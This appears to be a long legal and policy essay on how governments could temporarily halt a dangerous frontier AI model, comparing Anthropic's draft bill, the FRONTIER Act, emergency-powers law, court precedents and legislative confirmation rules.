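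Anthropic's Anthony Cimino calls the power to halt a model substantial and wants courts to guard it against abuse, but he accepts that the standard must not be so high that officials never use the power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Cimino's statement of the company's reasons in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI sees some sense in the caution of Anthropic's draft bill. In Mowshowitz's earlier post, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock notes that a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse an emergency shutdown power.

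The draft may not protect Anthropic from an order like the one it received in June. According to CNA, the draft would bar every other department from suspending a model. But Cimino says it would not replace export controls, which Commerce runs. A secretary who expected to lose before a judge could send another export letter instead.

### The case for halting first

Mowshowitz argues that the government has to take a dangerous model down first and debate the decision later, because some mistakes with frontier AI would be permanent. He notes that officials already did this in June, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion", and would prefer a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court. He takes the risk of abuse seriously, especially through threats, but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first.

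Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that Commerce would have to prove too much. It would need to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to that explanation. He adds that the draft appears to stop states from enforcing court orders that suspend a model. If he is right, the draft could make some dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

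Cimino compares the procedure to existing law on urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the labor secretary can ask a federal judge to stop work that threatens imminent death or serious injury. The judge can grant a temporary order, lasting at most five days, without hearing the employer. Mowshowitz replies that this is close to halting first and reviewing afterwards, and that workplace accidents pose an ordinary level of danger. The comparison still shows that a judge can approve an order beforehand without a full hearing.

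Cimino offered only to continue "the dialogue" on the court test. Baker Botts described the same court procedure on 5 November. Anthropic also proposed a version of it to California in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom dated 15 October. Evaluators would report dangers to the state attorney general, who could then ask a court to suspend a model's use or further development, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026). In its own letter to Newsom, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and outside auditors but did not propose letting a government block a model.

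A bipartisan Senate group discussed the opposite arrangement in September. The government would block an unsafe model, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The talks have not produced a bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, which relays anonymous claims from Punchbowl, reports that Anthropic objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power.

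### How quickly a judge can say yes

Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. Under the ordinary rules, they can do this without hearing the other side if sworn facts show that irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period.

Courts can rule on an emergency request within days, as they did in the Pentagon Papers case. On 15 June 1971, the Nixon administration asked a judge in New York to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He granted a temporary order the same day, held a hearing, and ruled against the government on 19 June. The Supreme Court decided the case on 30 June, 15 days after it began.

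In most emergencies, waiting two hours for a judge to rule would do little harm. The check was worth that delay even in the earlier example of a danger doing 20 billion dollars of harm a day. But a judge who has two hours and only the government's papers will probably approve almost anything that looks serious. The New York judge ruled against the newspaper at first but reversed that ruling after hearing both sides.

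Even a hurried application for a judge's approval can help deter abuse, because an official must put her reasons in writing and somebody must swear that the facts are true. She can't later claim different reasons without contradicting a court filing. Lawyers who doubt the evidence may also refuse to sign. These effects probably deter more abuse than the judge's first reading does, and requiring the same papers immediately after a halt could achieve most of them.

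### What due process allows

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. Due process usually requires notice and a hearing beforehand, but the Supreme Court has long made an exception for urgent dangers.

In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city health officials wanted to seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The company argued that it should get a hearing first, since the meat could stay in cold storage until then. The Court sided with the city. It reasoned that the company could sue for damages afterwards, and that the officials would then have to prove the poultry was bad, because their earlier opinion would not be binding.

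*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) concerned a law that let federal inspectors immediately stop strip mining that endangered the public. A lower court had found this power unconstitutional, partly because inspectors had issued some mistaken orders. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, noting that the law defined the danger fairly specifically and gave mine operators a prompt way to object. An operator could ask the interior secretary for temporary relief, the secretary had to answer within five days, and a court could review a refusal.

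For less obvious cases, courts use the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man lost his disability benefits before he had a hearing. A court weighs:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
- what the government would lose by providing that safeguard.

The Court ruled against Eldridge, largely because medical reports were fairly reliable and he could receive missed payments retroactively if he won. A halted developer has a stronger claim to a prior hearing, because tests of frontier models are less reliable and nobody would repay its lost sales. But in a real emergency the government's interest is so great that a court would almost certainly let it act before a hearing.

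The FRONTIER Act's 45-day bar on most lawsuits is more doubtful. Its provisional orders resemble those in *Hodel*, but a company denied relief cannot go to court while the order is in force, and the Act defines danger vaguely, as "present or impending". The government could cite *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), in which the Court let regulators suspend an indicted bank president and take up to 90 days to decide his challenge. But a grand jury had already found probable cause to charge him, so someone other than the regulator had examined the evidence. A 45-day wait would therefore be easier to defend if an IVO had referred the model than if the secretary had acted alone.

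### Seven days to persuade a court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires officials to get an order from a special court before they wiretap a suspected foreign agent inside the United States. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise the wiretap without first getting an order. He must have grounds that would justify one, tell a judge at once, and apply to the court within seven days. Without the court's approval, the surveillance must end within seven days, and the government generally cannot use what it learned.

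A halt law could work the same way. In the water-plant example, the secretary orders the company at noon on Monday to block the three accounts and disable the model's coding. Her lawyers immediately notify a duty judge in Washington. By Tuesday, the company has the test results and can ask the judge to narrow the order. By Thursday, the secretary has filed her full application, with sworn statements from the people who ran the tests. The judge hears both sides over the weekend. The restrictions end at noon the following Monday unless the judge has approved them.

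| | AEGIS draft | FRONTIER Act | Seven-day hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before a court rules | Running | Halted | Halted |
| Who has to go to court | The government | The company, after a final order | The government |
| If the court is slow | The danger continues | The halt continues | The halt lapses |

Requiring the government to go to court protects a company that is afraid to sue. Anthropic stayed out of the June lawsuit over its own models, but under the hybrid a judge would have examined the order anyway. The short limit also weakens the threat of a halt. In the earlier example, a company would concede up to $175 million if it expected to wait seven days for a court, compared with $1.125 billion if it expected to wait 45 days.

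The hybrid's main weakness is that the order lapses automatically. If the judge falls ill or the tests take longer than expected, a dangerous model could return to service before she rules. The law could let her extend the order once, for perhaps three days, if she finds that the government did not cause the delay. She should also be able to allow part of the model's service to resume while she considers the rest.

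The surveillance court's record gives reasons for caution. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected only about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications, partly because the government prepared them carefully and judges demanded changes before approving them. But in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which judges had approved. The judges had heard only the government's account, and Page could not correct it because he did not know about the wiretap.

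A company under a halt order knows about it immediately, so there is no similar reason to exclude it. That makes the hybrid more promising for AI than for surveillance. But Congress should probably expect pressure to lengthen the deadline. Congress set the emergency period for wiretaps at 24 hours in 1978, then raised it to 72 hours after the September 11 attacks and to seven days in 2008.

### Should judges trust the executive in an emergency?

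The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think courts should interfere very little in emergencies. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that judges know less than officials about a new threat, and that legal rules made for ordinary times may not suit it. Officials make mistakes, but Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to think judges would correct more mistakes than they added. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than law does.

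Much of this applies to the first hours of an AI emergency. A judge would have to learn how a model works while officials tell her that people may die tonight. If she wrongly suspends the order, she can't undo the harm. But the argument gets weaker each day, as the evidence becomes clearer and the company has time to reply. It therefore justifies letting officials act first, but it doesn't justify keeping courts out for 45 days.

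David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer, replied in a 2008 review that governments in emergencies tend to sacrifice the rights of a few people with little political power. Voters who feel safer as a result will not protect those people. An AI company is rich, but the same problem can arise when a halt harms one unpopular firm and its customers blame the firm. The public also cannot judge the danger if the government keeps the evidence secret.

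Stephen Holmes, another critic, questions whether emergencies call for fewer rules. In a 2009 article, he points out that hospital staff follow fixed procedures in an emergency because a rushed mistake, such as giving the wrong blood, can kill. By this reasoning, a secretary should have a checklist ready before the crisis: repeat the test, ask whether a filter would be enough, and call the duty judge.

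*Korematsu v. United States* (1944), though far graver than any halt of a product, shows what can go wrong when judges defer to the government's claim of urgency. The Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, accepting the army's claim that it had no time to separate loyal people from disloyal ones. General John DeWitt's original report had said that time was not the problem, because he thought it impossible to tell them apart. War Department officials had him change the text, and his staff burned copies of the original. Researchers found a surviving copy about forty years later.

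If judges could not have known this, as Posner and Vermeule might answer, that is a better reason to make officials disclose early drafts than to trust the final one. In the litigation over Anthropic and the Pentagon, much of Judge Lin's evidence of retaliation came from a disclosed memo and emails. Congress could make disagreements like hers with the D.C. Circuit less likely by writing the standard of review into the law, as Anthropic's draft tries to do.

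### Secret and technical evidence

Some evidence for a halt may come from spies or intercepted messages. The government can show such evidence to a judge privately, but then the AI company can't offer an innocent explanation for it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered an order from President Obama that forced a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court ruled that the company had a right to see and reply to the unclassified evidence, but not the classified material, even though the case involved national security.

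A halt law could go further by letting lawyers with security clearances see the secret evidence on the company's behalf. They would be less useful because they could not discuss it freely with the company's engineers. But judging what a model can do usually does not require secrets that must be kept from the developer. The government could show the company the test that the model failed while withholding how it learned that a terrorist group wanted to use the model. In June, Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order against Anthropic nor the reasons for it, which made outside criticism harder.

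Judges disagree about how closely they should examine technical evidence. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in petrol, Judge David Bazelon warned that "technically illiterate judges" would be unreliable reviewers of scientific evidence. He wanted courts to check that agencies followed a fair and open procedure. His colleague Harold Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough to tell whether an agency's reasoning made sense.

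A judge could usefully assess a halt order without understanding how a model's weights produce an answer. She would need to know how often the attack worked, whether it would cause the harm the official fears, whether competing models can do the same, and whether a filter would stop it. Federal rules already let judges appoint their own experts. If the court kept a list of specialists with security clearances and no ties to the developers, a judge could appoint one within hours.

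This would not settle every case, because two competent experts might agree that a model gave a novice useful advice about a virus and still disagree about whether the novice could grow it. The judge would then have to decide which side should lose if the doubt remains. In the first week this should probably be the company, because the order is short and the harm may be irreversible. After that, the government should have to persuade the judge.

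### How a court can recognise a pretext

Courts rarely reject a decision because they disbelieve the official's reason, but the Supreme Court did so in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

But emails and testimony showed that Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His staff looked for another agency to request it, approaching immigration officials and the Department of Homeland Security before the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers. Commerce staff then helped with the request that Ross later cited. The Justice Department refused to meet census experts who thought they had a better way to get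 the data.

Chief Justice Roberts concluded that the explanation "seems to have been contrived". He and four other justices sent the decision back to the department, although he and a different four had found that the evidence could have supported adding the question. A judge reviewing a halt order would miss such a pretext if she asked only whether some danger exists.

The plaintiffs had two advantages that an AI company might lack. First, a trial judge had ordered Commerce to hand over material beyond its official file, which courts normally allow only after a strong sign of bad faith. Second, delay hurt the government because the census had a printing deadline. The case took 15 months, and the government dropped the question soon afterwards. In a halt case, delay would help an official who wanted to spoil a product launch.

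In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), a year before the census ruling, the Court upheld a ban on travel from several countries despite President Trump's public remarks about Muslims. The majority considered those remarks but asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to national security. A judge reviewing an AI halt could follow the census case and examine how the decision was made, or she could follow the travel case and might accept a plausible danger as enough.

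Congress could help the judge by requiring the secretary to file with her application all tests of the model and its competitors, any messages with the White House or rival developers about the company, and every demand she had made of the company. A careful secretary would avoid writing anything incriminating, but she would still have difficulty explaining why she halted one model but not an equally dangerous competitor.

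### Orders that end before a ruling

MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* reports that one option the Congressional Research Service gave lawmakers in July was to let the courts resolve the disputes before Congress intervened. Waiting is unlikely to resolve much if officials can end an order before the court rules, as they did in June, and leave the court without a live dispute.

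Courts can review an order that has already expired if the dispute is likely to recur and such orders end too soon for a court to finish reviewing them. The Supreme Court used this exception in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) to review ten-day suspensions of trading in a company's shares, which the regulator had renewed for more than a year. A developer could make the same argument, but it would have to show that it was reasonably likely to face a similar order again.

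The hybrid does not fully solve this problem, because a secretary could halt a model on Monday and withdraw the order on Sunday. Surveillance law partly addresses this by restricting the use of information whenever officials end surveillance without getting court approval. A halt law could require the secretary to file her application even if she has withdrawn the order, and let the judge rule on whether the order was justified. The judge could also cancel any promises the company made to get its model back. Otherwise, a secretary might be able to use a six-day halt to extract free computing power from the company.

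### Getting a model back, and getting paid

A company that wants a court to suspend an order during a lawsuit must usually show that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The judge also weighs the public interest. When Anthropic asked for this relief against the Pentagon, it cited partners rethinking contracts and agencies removing Claude, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The Pentagon replied that the posts by Trump and Hegseth had no legal force and so could not be causing irreparable harm, but Judge Lin granted the relief.

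Lost money usually doesn't count as irreparable harm, because a court can award compensation later. It can count if the government is immune from paying, which it often is. A judge can also suspend only part of the order, for example by restoring service to hospitals or allowing everything except the dangerous capability.

Customers who sue would find it harder to get the order blocked for everyone. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges should generally not issue injunctions broader than necessary to protect the people suing. If Legion LegalTech had won an injunction in June, it might have regained access only for itself. The justices left open whether a court could still cancel the order for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, where that Act applies.

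Neither the developer nor its customers could count on compensation for a wrongful halt. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, but in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The law that allows people to sue the federal government for negligence excludes most policy decisions. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Court refused to let people seek damages from federal officials personally for First Amendment retaliation.

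In the Chicago poultry case, the Court excused the lack of an earlier hearing partly because the owner could recover its losses afterwards. A developer under a federal halt order might get neither an earlier hearing nor compensation. Having a judge issue the order would not solve the compensation problem. A private party that asks a federal court for a preliminary injunction usually has to provide money to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proves wrong, but the government is exempt.

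Congress could create a right to compensation, but an official whose department had to pay it might hesitate to stop a dangerous model. At 50 million dollars a day, a seven-day halt would cost 350 million, while her department would be charged nothing if she failed to order a halt that was needed. Paying compensation from a fund financed by a fee on all frontier developers would reduce that problem. The fund could pay when a judge finds that the secretary lacked reasonable grounds, starting with customers, because they could not have fixed the model.

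### Does a halt restrain speech?

A developer could also argue that a model's answers are speech and that stopping the model therefore violates the First Amendment. Courts have not settled this. In May 2025, in an early ruling in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Appeals courts have held that computer code can be speech, but they have given the government more freedom to regulate what the code does than what it expresses.

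The answer may depend on what the order stops. Blocking a tool that breaks into computers looks like regulating conduct, while shutting down a model that millions of people use to read and write about politics affects far more speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law that could close the app in the United States, and upheld the law because of the danger that China would collect users' data. The Court asked whether the law burdened substantially more speech than necessary. A filter for attack code would be much easier to defend under that test than a full shutdown.

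Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that stop speech before it happens. The government lost the Pentagon Papers case because it could not justify one. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A halt order could fail for the same reason if another model gives the same answers.

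If courts treated a halt as a prior restraint, they would probably demand quick review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court promptly, prove that the film is unprotected, and hold it back only briefly while the judge decides. Six years later, the Court applied similar limits to customs officers who seized obscene pictures, giving them 14 days to start a case and the judge 60 days to decide it. The seven-day hybrid would fit those limits, but the FRONTIER Act might not, because it leaves it to the company to start the case and bars most early lawsuits.

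## What keeps a temporary halt from becoming permanent?

Most emergency orders have an end date, but the law usually lets someone extend it. A national emergency that President Carter declared in 1979 was still in force in 2026 because later presidents kept renewing it. In the 1970s, the US securities regulator had the power to stop trading in a company's shares for ten days, but it used that power to impose halts of more than a year. How long an AI halt lasts would depend mainly on who has to act to continue it and what happens if nobody acts.

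### A notice once a year

In the early 1970s, a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force. The oldest dated from the bank failures of 1933, and another, from 1950, concerned "communist imperialism". Congress ended them with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, a new emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing it.

The notices have become routine. The oldest emergency still in force is Carter's, which blocks Iranian government property (Brennan Center for Justice, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, 2026). The number in force rose from 30 in February 2019, by the Congressional Research Service's count (Aftergood, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, 2019), to 48 by March 2026 (The Preamble, *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*).

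Even the yearly renewal deadline is a weak limit. The Brennan Center for Justice notes that a 1995 emergency over Iran's oil industry "technically lapsed" for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, yet presidents have kept renewing it. A president can also let one emergency expire after declaring another that serves the same purpose. President Obama declared a replacement for an emergency that protected Russian property connected with a uranium deal, then let the original expire a year later, in June 2013.

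The National Emergencies Act also requires each chamber of Congress to "meet to consider a vote" every six months on ending an emergency. Romano Mazzoli, a Kentucky congressman, told the House in 1975 that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips" with emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's report *National Emergencies Act* (2025) finds that a Senate committee held the review twice around 1980, under a chairman who had helped to design the law. The report found no public record of another such discussion for about 25 years. Both chambers now treat the review as a chance to vote if a member proposes it. A similar duty in a halt law would probably fail too, because the emergency continues whether or not Congress reviews it.

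### Why Congress can rarely end an emergency

The 1976 Act originally let simple majorities in both chambers of Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) made that impossible. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge had suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives overruled the decision with a resolution of its own. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only through a law that both chambers pass and the president has a chance to veto.

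Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 to comply with the Supreme Court's ruling in INS v. Chadha. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that it made little practical difference, because a president who disagreed with Congress would produce the same impasse either way. He was too optimistic, because a president can now veto the resolution that ends his own emergency, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

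In 2019, Congress gave President Trump much less money than he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, so he declared an emergency that let him take funds from military construction. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. A second attempt to end the emergency failed that autumn, and the emergency lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office.

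Members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end national emergencies by early 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. One became law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. President Biden, who signed it, had already planned to end that emergency a month later.

Party leaders can also try to prevent the vote. In February 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson wanted a rule to block challenges to Trump's tariffs, but three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US House backs bid to end Canadian tariffs* (2026). The next day, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. AP (2026) called the vote "largely symbolic" because the measure would still need Trump's signature. The two-thirds majority needed to override a veto is hard to reach even on uncontroversial matters. KSL's *Republican-led House fails to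 override Trump vetoes* reports that the House could not override Trump's vetoes of two water projects that Congress had approved unanimously.

If the law had required Congress to approve the Canada emergency, a 219 to 211 vote against it would have been enough to end it. *Chadha* does not forbid such a rule, because the original statute sets the end date and any extension must pass both chambers and go to the president, like any other law.

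### Thirty-seven orders in a row

An end date can bind officials without a vote in Congress if a court enforces it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days without notice or a hearing. In April 1975 it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, after Canadian police began investigating whether people had manipulated the share price. It then issued one ten-day order after another, 37 in all, until May 1976, deciding each time that the public interest required a suspension. Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares, sued and argued the case himself.

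In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the SEC could not issue a series of ten-day suspension orders "based upon a single set of circumstances". Other parts of the same law allowed longer suspensions, but only after notice and a chance to be heard. The SEC objected that getting a court injunction took too much time and evidence. Rehnquist replied that Congress had evidently considered ten days long enough to gather the evidence. The SEC also claimed to have had three separate reasons for the suspensions, but he noted that even if that were true, 34 of the orders had no new reason behind them.

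The ruling came late. By its own account, the SEC had been issuing suspension orders back to back since 1944, and a Senate committee had accepted the practice in the 1960s. Justice William Brennan noted in a separate opinion that one suspension had lasted 13 years and that the SEC never published its reasons. Trading in Canadian Javelin had resumed two years before Sloan won. A developer whose model was offline would need a court to enforce the end date within weeks.

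### Old evidence and a fresh finding

*Sloan* would be less useful against a renewal under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill expressly allows renewals. After a provisional order of up to 45 days, the secretary can issue a 90-day final order and keep renewing it. Renewal requires a "fresh finding", according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but the SEC in *Sloan* also made a new finding every ten days. With one provisional order, one final order and three renewals, the secretary could keep a model offline for 405 days.

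The secretary could probably base a new finding on old evidence. The secretary must judge the facts at the time of renewal, but a test from March may still be accurate in June if nobody has changed the model. Relying on that test is fair when the company has refused to repair the fault, but unfair when it has installed a new filter that officials have not bothered to test.

Congress could define "fresh" more strictly by requiring a test of the current version in the two weeks before each renewal, along with the same test on competing models. In the water-plant example, repeating the attack would take a day or two. The comparison with competitors becomes more important with each renewal, because a halt prevents less harm once other models can do the same thing.

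A dishonest secretary might also alternate between final and provisional orders, because courts generally cannot review a provisional order while it is in force. If a company sued over a final order, the secretary could let that order lapse and issue a new provisional one, delaying the company's case by up to 45 days. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring materially different facts for a second provisional order.

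But people keep finding new ways around models' filters, and the secretary could call each one a material difference. The company could not easily challenge that in court until she issued another final order. Congress could fix this by letting the court that already has the company's case decide immediately whether the facts are new.

### Rules under which silence ends the emergency

Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency continues if Congress does nothing. Other laws and proposals reverse this.

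| Law or proposal | First period | Who can continue it | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | One year | The president, by notice | The president can keep renewing |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to 45 days | The secretary, by a new finding | The secretary can keep renewing |
| Ackerman's proposal | One or two weeks | The legislature, by growing majorities | The emergency ends |
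| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Seven days after ministers present the rules | Both Houses of Parliament | The rules lapse |
| ARTICLE ONE Act | 30 days | Congress, by a law | The emergency ends |

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes a scheme for the mass detentions that might follow a terrorist attack. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or two if it is not. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, continuing it would require 60 per cent for the next two months, 70 per cent for two more, and 80 per cent from then on.

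For the order issued on 1 March 2027 in the earlier example, this would mean a first vote by 8 March. If Congress approved the order for two months, keeping it in force would then take the votes of 261 of the 435 House members by 8 May, 305 by 8 July and 348 by 8 September. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in that House, so unless the final count adds two more, extending the order past 8 May would require votes from both parties.

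Ackerman expects these rising thresholds to make officials more careful from the start, because they know they will soon need their opponents' votes. His proposal also stops officials from ending one emergency and declaring another to avoid the higher threshold. If the last vote required 80 per cent, a new emergency would also need 80 per cent at first, and the threshold would fall only gradually.

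A simple majority vote to renew a halt may be too weak a check on its own. Ackerman points out that Israel's parliament can renew an emergency for a year at a time by simple majority, and that the country had been under one since its founding. But requiring 80 per cent to renew a halt would let 21 senators put a dangerous model back into service. He accepts such a veto partly because detaining innocent people gets worse with time and because he expects the public's need for reassurance to fade, whereas a dangerous model stays dangerous until somebody repairs it.

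Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 uses ordinary majorities and very short deadlines. Ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage and existing laws might be too slow or too weak. These regulations could probably include an order to stop running a model. Ministers must present them to Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers can make new ones, but Parliament must then vote again. If Parliament is in recess, it must return within days.

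Ministers have avoided these rules by never using the Act's emergency powers. They imposed England's first COVID-19 lockdown under an older public health law, which lets regulations run for 28 days, not counting longer recesses, before a vote. The House of Commons approved the lockdown on 4 May 2020, 39 days after it began. The Commerce Department also chose an existing law with weaker checks in June 2026. A strict confirmation rule for AI would need an exclusivity clause to stop officials from using a weaker law instead.

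### The ARTICLE ONE Act

The main American attempt to reverse the default is the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Chip Roy, a Texas Republican. It would end a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a law approving it, and would require another law for each yearly renewal. If Congress did not approve, the president could not declare an emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of his term. This rule against repeated declarations is stronger than the FRONTIER Act's.

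The bill also limits the usual ways of avoiding a vote. A committee would have ten days to consider a resolution of approval before losing control of it. The Senate could debate the resolution for at most ten hours, so a minority could not block it with a filibuster. Members could strike individual powers from the president's list and approve the rest. If an AI law copied this procedure, they could approve a filter while rejecting a shutdown.

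Lawmakers from both parties have supported this idea for years without enacting it. According to FAS (2019), an early version had 18 Republican cosponsors in the Senate, but it exempted emergencies under IEEPA, which accounted for all but three of the 34 then in force. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, lists the REPUBLIC Act as a bill with similar renewal rules and wants those rules to cover existing emergencies too.

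None of these bills would have affected the June order against Anthropic, and none would cover a halt order under the FRONTIER Act, because neither order requires a national emergency. If Congress wanted AI halts to require its confirmation, it would have to write that requirement into the AI law itself.

### How emergency powers have worked abroad

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied whether such rules make a difference. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), they built an index from six features of each country's constitutional emergency provisions. *This time is different?*, an article on the COVID-19 pandemic, divides the index into one part that measures what a government gains by declaring an emergency and another that measures how hard it is to declare one.

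In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) looked at what happened after natural disasters. This is a useful test because a government cannot choose how strong an earthquake will be. Even after adjusting for the severity of the disaster, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages, although emergency powers are supposed to save lives. Human rights also suffered more in countries where governments could easily declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

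These are correlations, and countries with weak institutions may both write generous emergency powers and handle earthquakes badly. Halting one company's model is also a much smaller act than declaring a national emergency. The results still count against the assumption that giving an official more power makes people safer in a crisis.

The evidence on legislative approval is less encouraging. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) compared 853 emergency declarations with the constitutions that governed them and classified 115 as unlawful, about one in seven. Autocratic governments made unlawful declarations more often than democratic ones. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve them.

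One explanation is that governments bound by more rules have more opportunities to violate them. Another is that some governments ignore a check that is too hard to satisfy. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, also found that large disasters were more likely to lead to a state of emergency where the legislature had more power. Governments may be more willing to declare one when lawmakers share the responsibility. Requiring lawmakers to confirm an AI halt might therefore make halts more legitimate without making them rarer.

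### Could Congress confirm a halt?

Congress is often away. In September 2026, the House was about to start a break that would last until after the November elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Under a 30-day rule, an order issued on 21 September would have lapsed on 21 October without a House vote, even if the danger was real. A dishonest official could have timed a 30-day halt for the break, knowing that nobody would debate it. The ARTICLE ONE Act would let leaders recall members, but only if the leaders of both parties in both chambers agreed. The British rule is better because it requires Parliament to return.

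Secret evidence is another difficulty, because legislators can't publicly debate a new way around a model's filters without teaching people how to use it. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on special oversight committees, which could see every document immediately and brief other members in secret if necessary. In the United States, that majority would go to the party that does not hold the presidency, even if it controls Congress. For an AI halt, such a committee could receive the full test results, while other members voted on the basis of a summary that left out how to bypass the filters.

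Lobbying could distort the vote more than it would a judge's ruling. A halted developer could ask its customers to call their representatives, and its competitors would gain from keeping it offline. Leading the Future, a political group that spends on elections to oppose strict AI regulation, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A member voting on a halt of Anthropic's models might have to consider who would fund the next campaign against her.

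Party loyalty can also change quickly under pressure. In June 2026, the Senate approved a House measure against the war in Iran by 50 votes to 48 (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026). Trump then berated Republican senators, and they rejected another resolution that same week (PBS News, *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them*, 2026). A president who wanted to punish an AI company could apply the same pressure. Still, he would have to win a public vote to keep the halt in force, while under the current bills he would need only a cabinet secretary's signature to renew it.

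### A law against one company

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three government employees whom a congressman had accused of subversion. A vote to keep one company's model offline also singles out a target and seriously harms it.

The resolution would probably survive anyway if it clearly served to protect the public. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a law that took control of Nixon's papers, because Congress had good reasons other than punishment. In 2018, the D.C. Circuit upheld a law banning Kaspersky Lab's software from federal computers, which Congress had passed out of concern about Russian interference. A resolution that ended when the company fixed its model would look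 protective. A resolution with no such condition, passed after a debate full of insults about the company's politics, would be much easier to challenge.

A vote in Congress to confirm a halt could also weaken the courts' review. Judges can ask whether a secretary's stated reasons are the real ones, but they rarely investigate the motives behind a law. If Congress confirmed a dishonest order, the government would argue that the secretary's motives no longer mattered. A halt law could avoid this by borrowing from the ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill under which a vote to approve an emergency would not give the president any new legal authority. The halt law could add that confirmation only extends the deadline and leaves the company's case in court unchanged.

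### Confirming each order or a general emergency

Congress could instead vote on whether a general AI emergency exists and let the secretary choose which models to halt. That vote would not name a company, so it would largely avoid the attainder problem. Companies would also have less reason to support it to hurt a competitor, since the secretary might halt their models next. In a fast-moving crisis, Congress could vote once rather than on every order.

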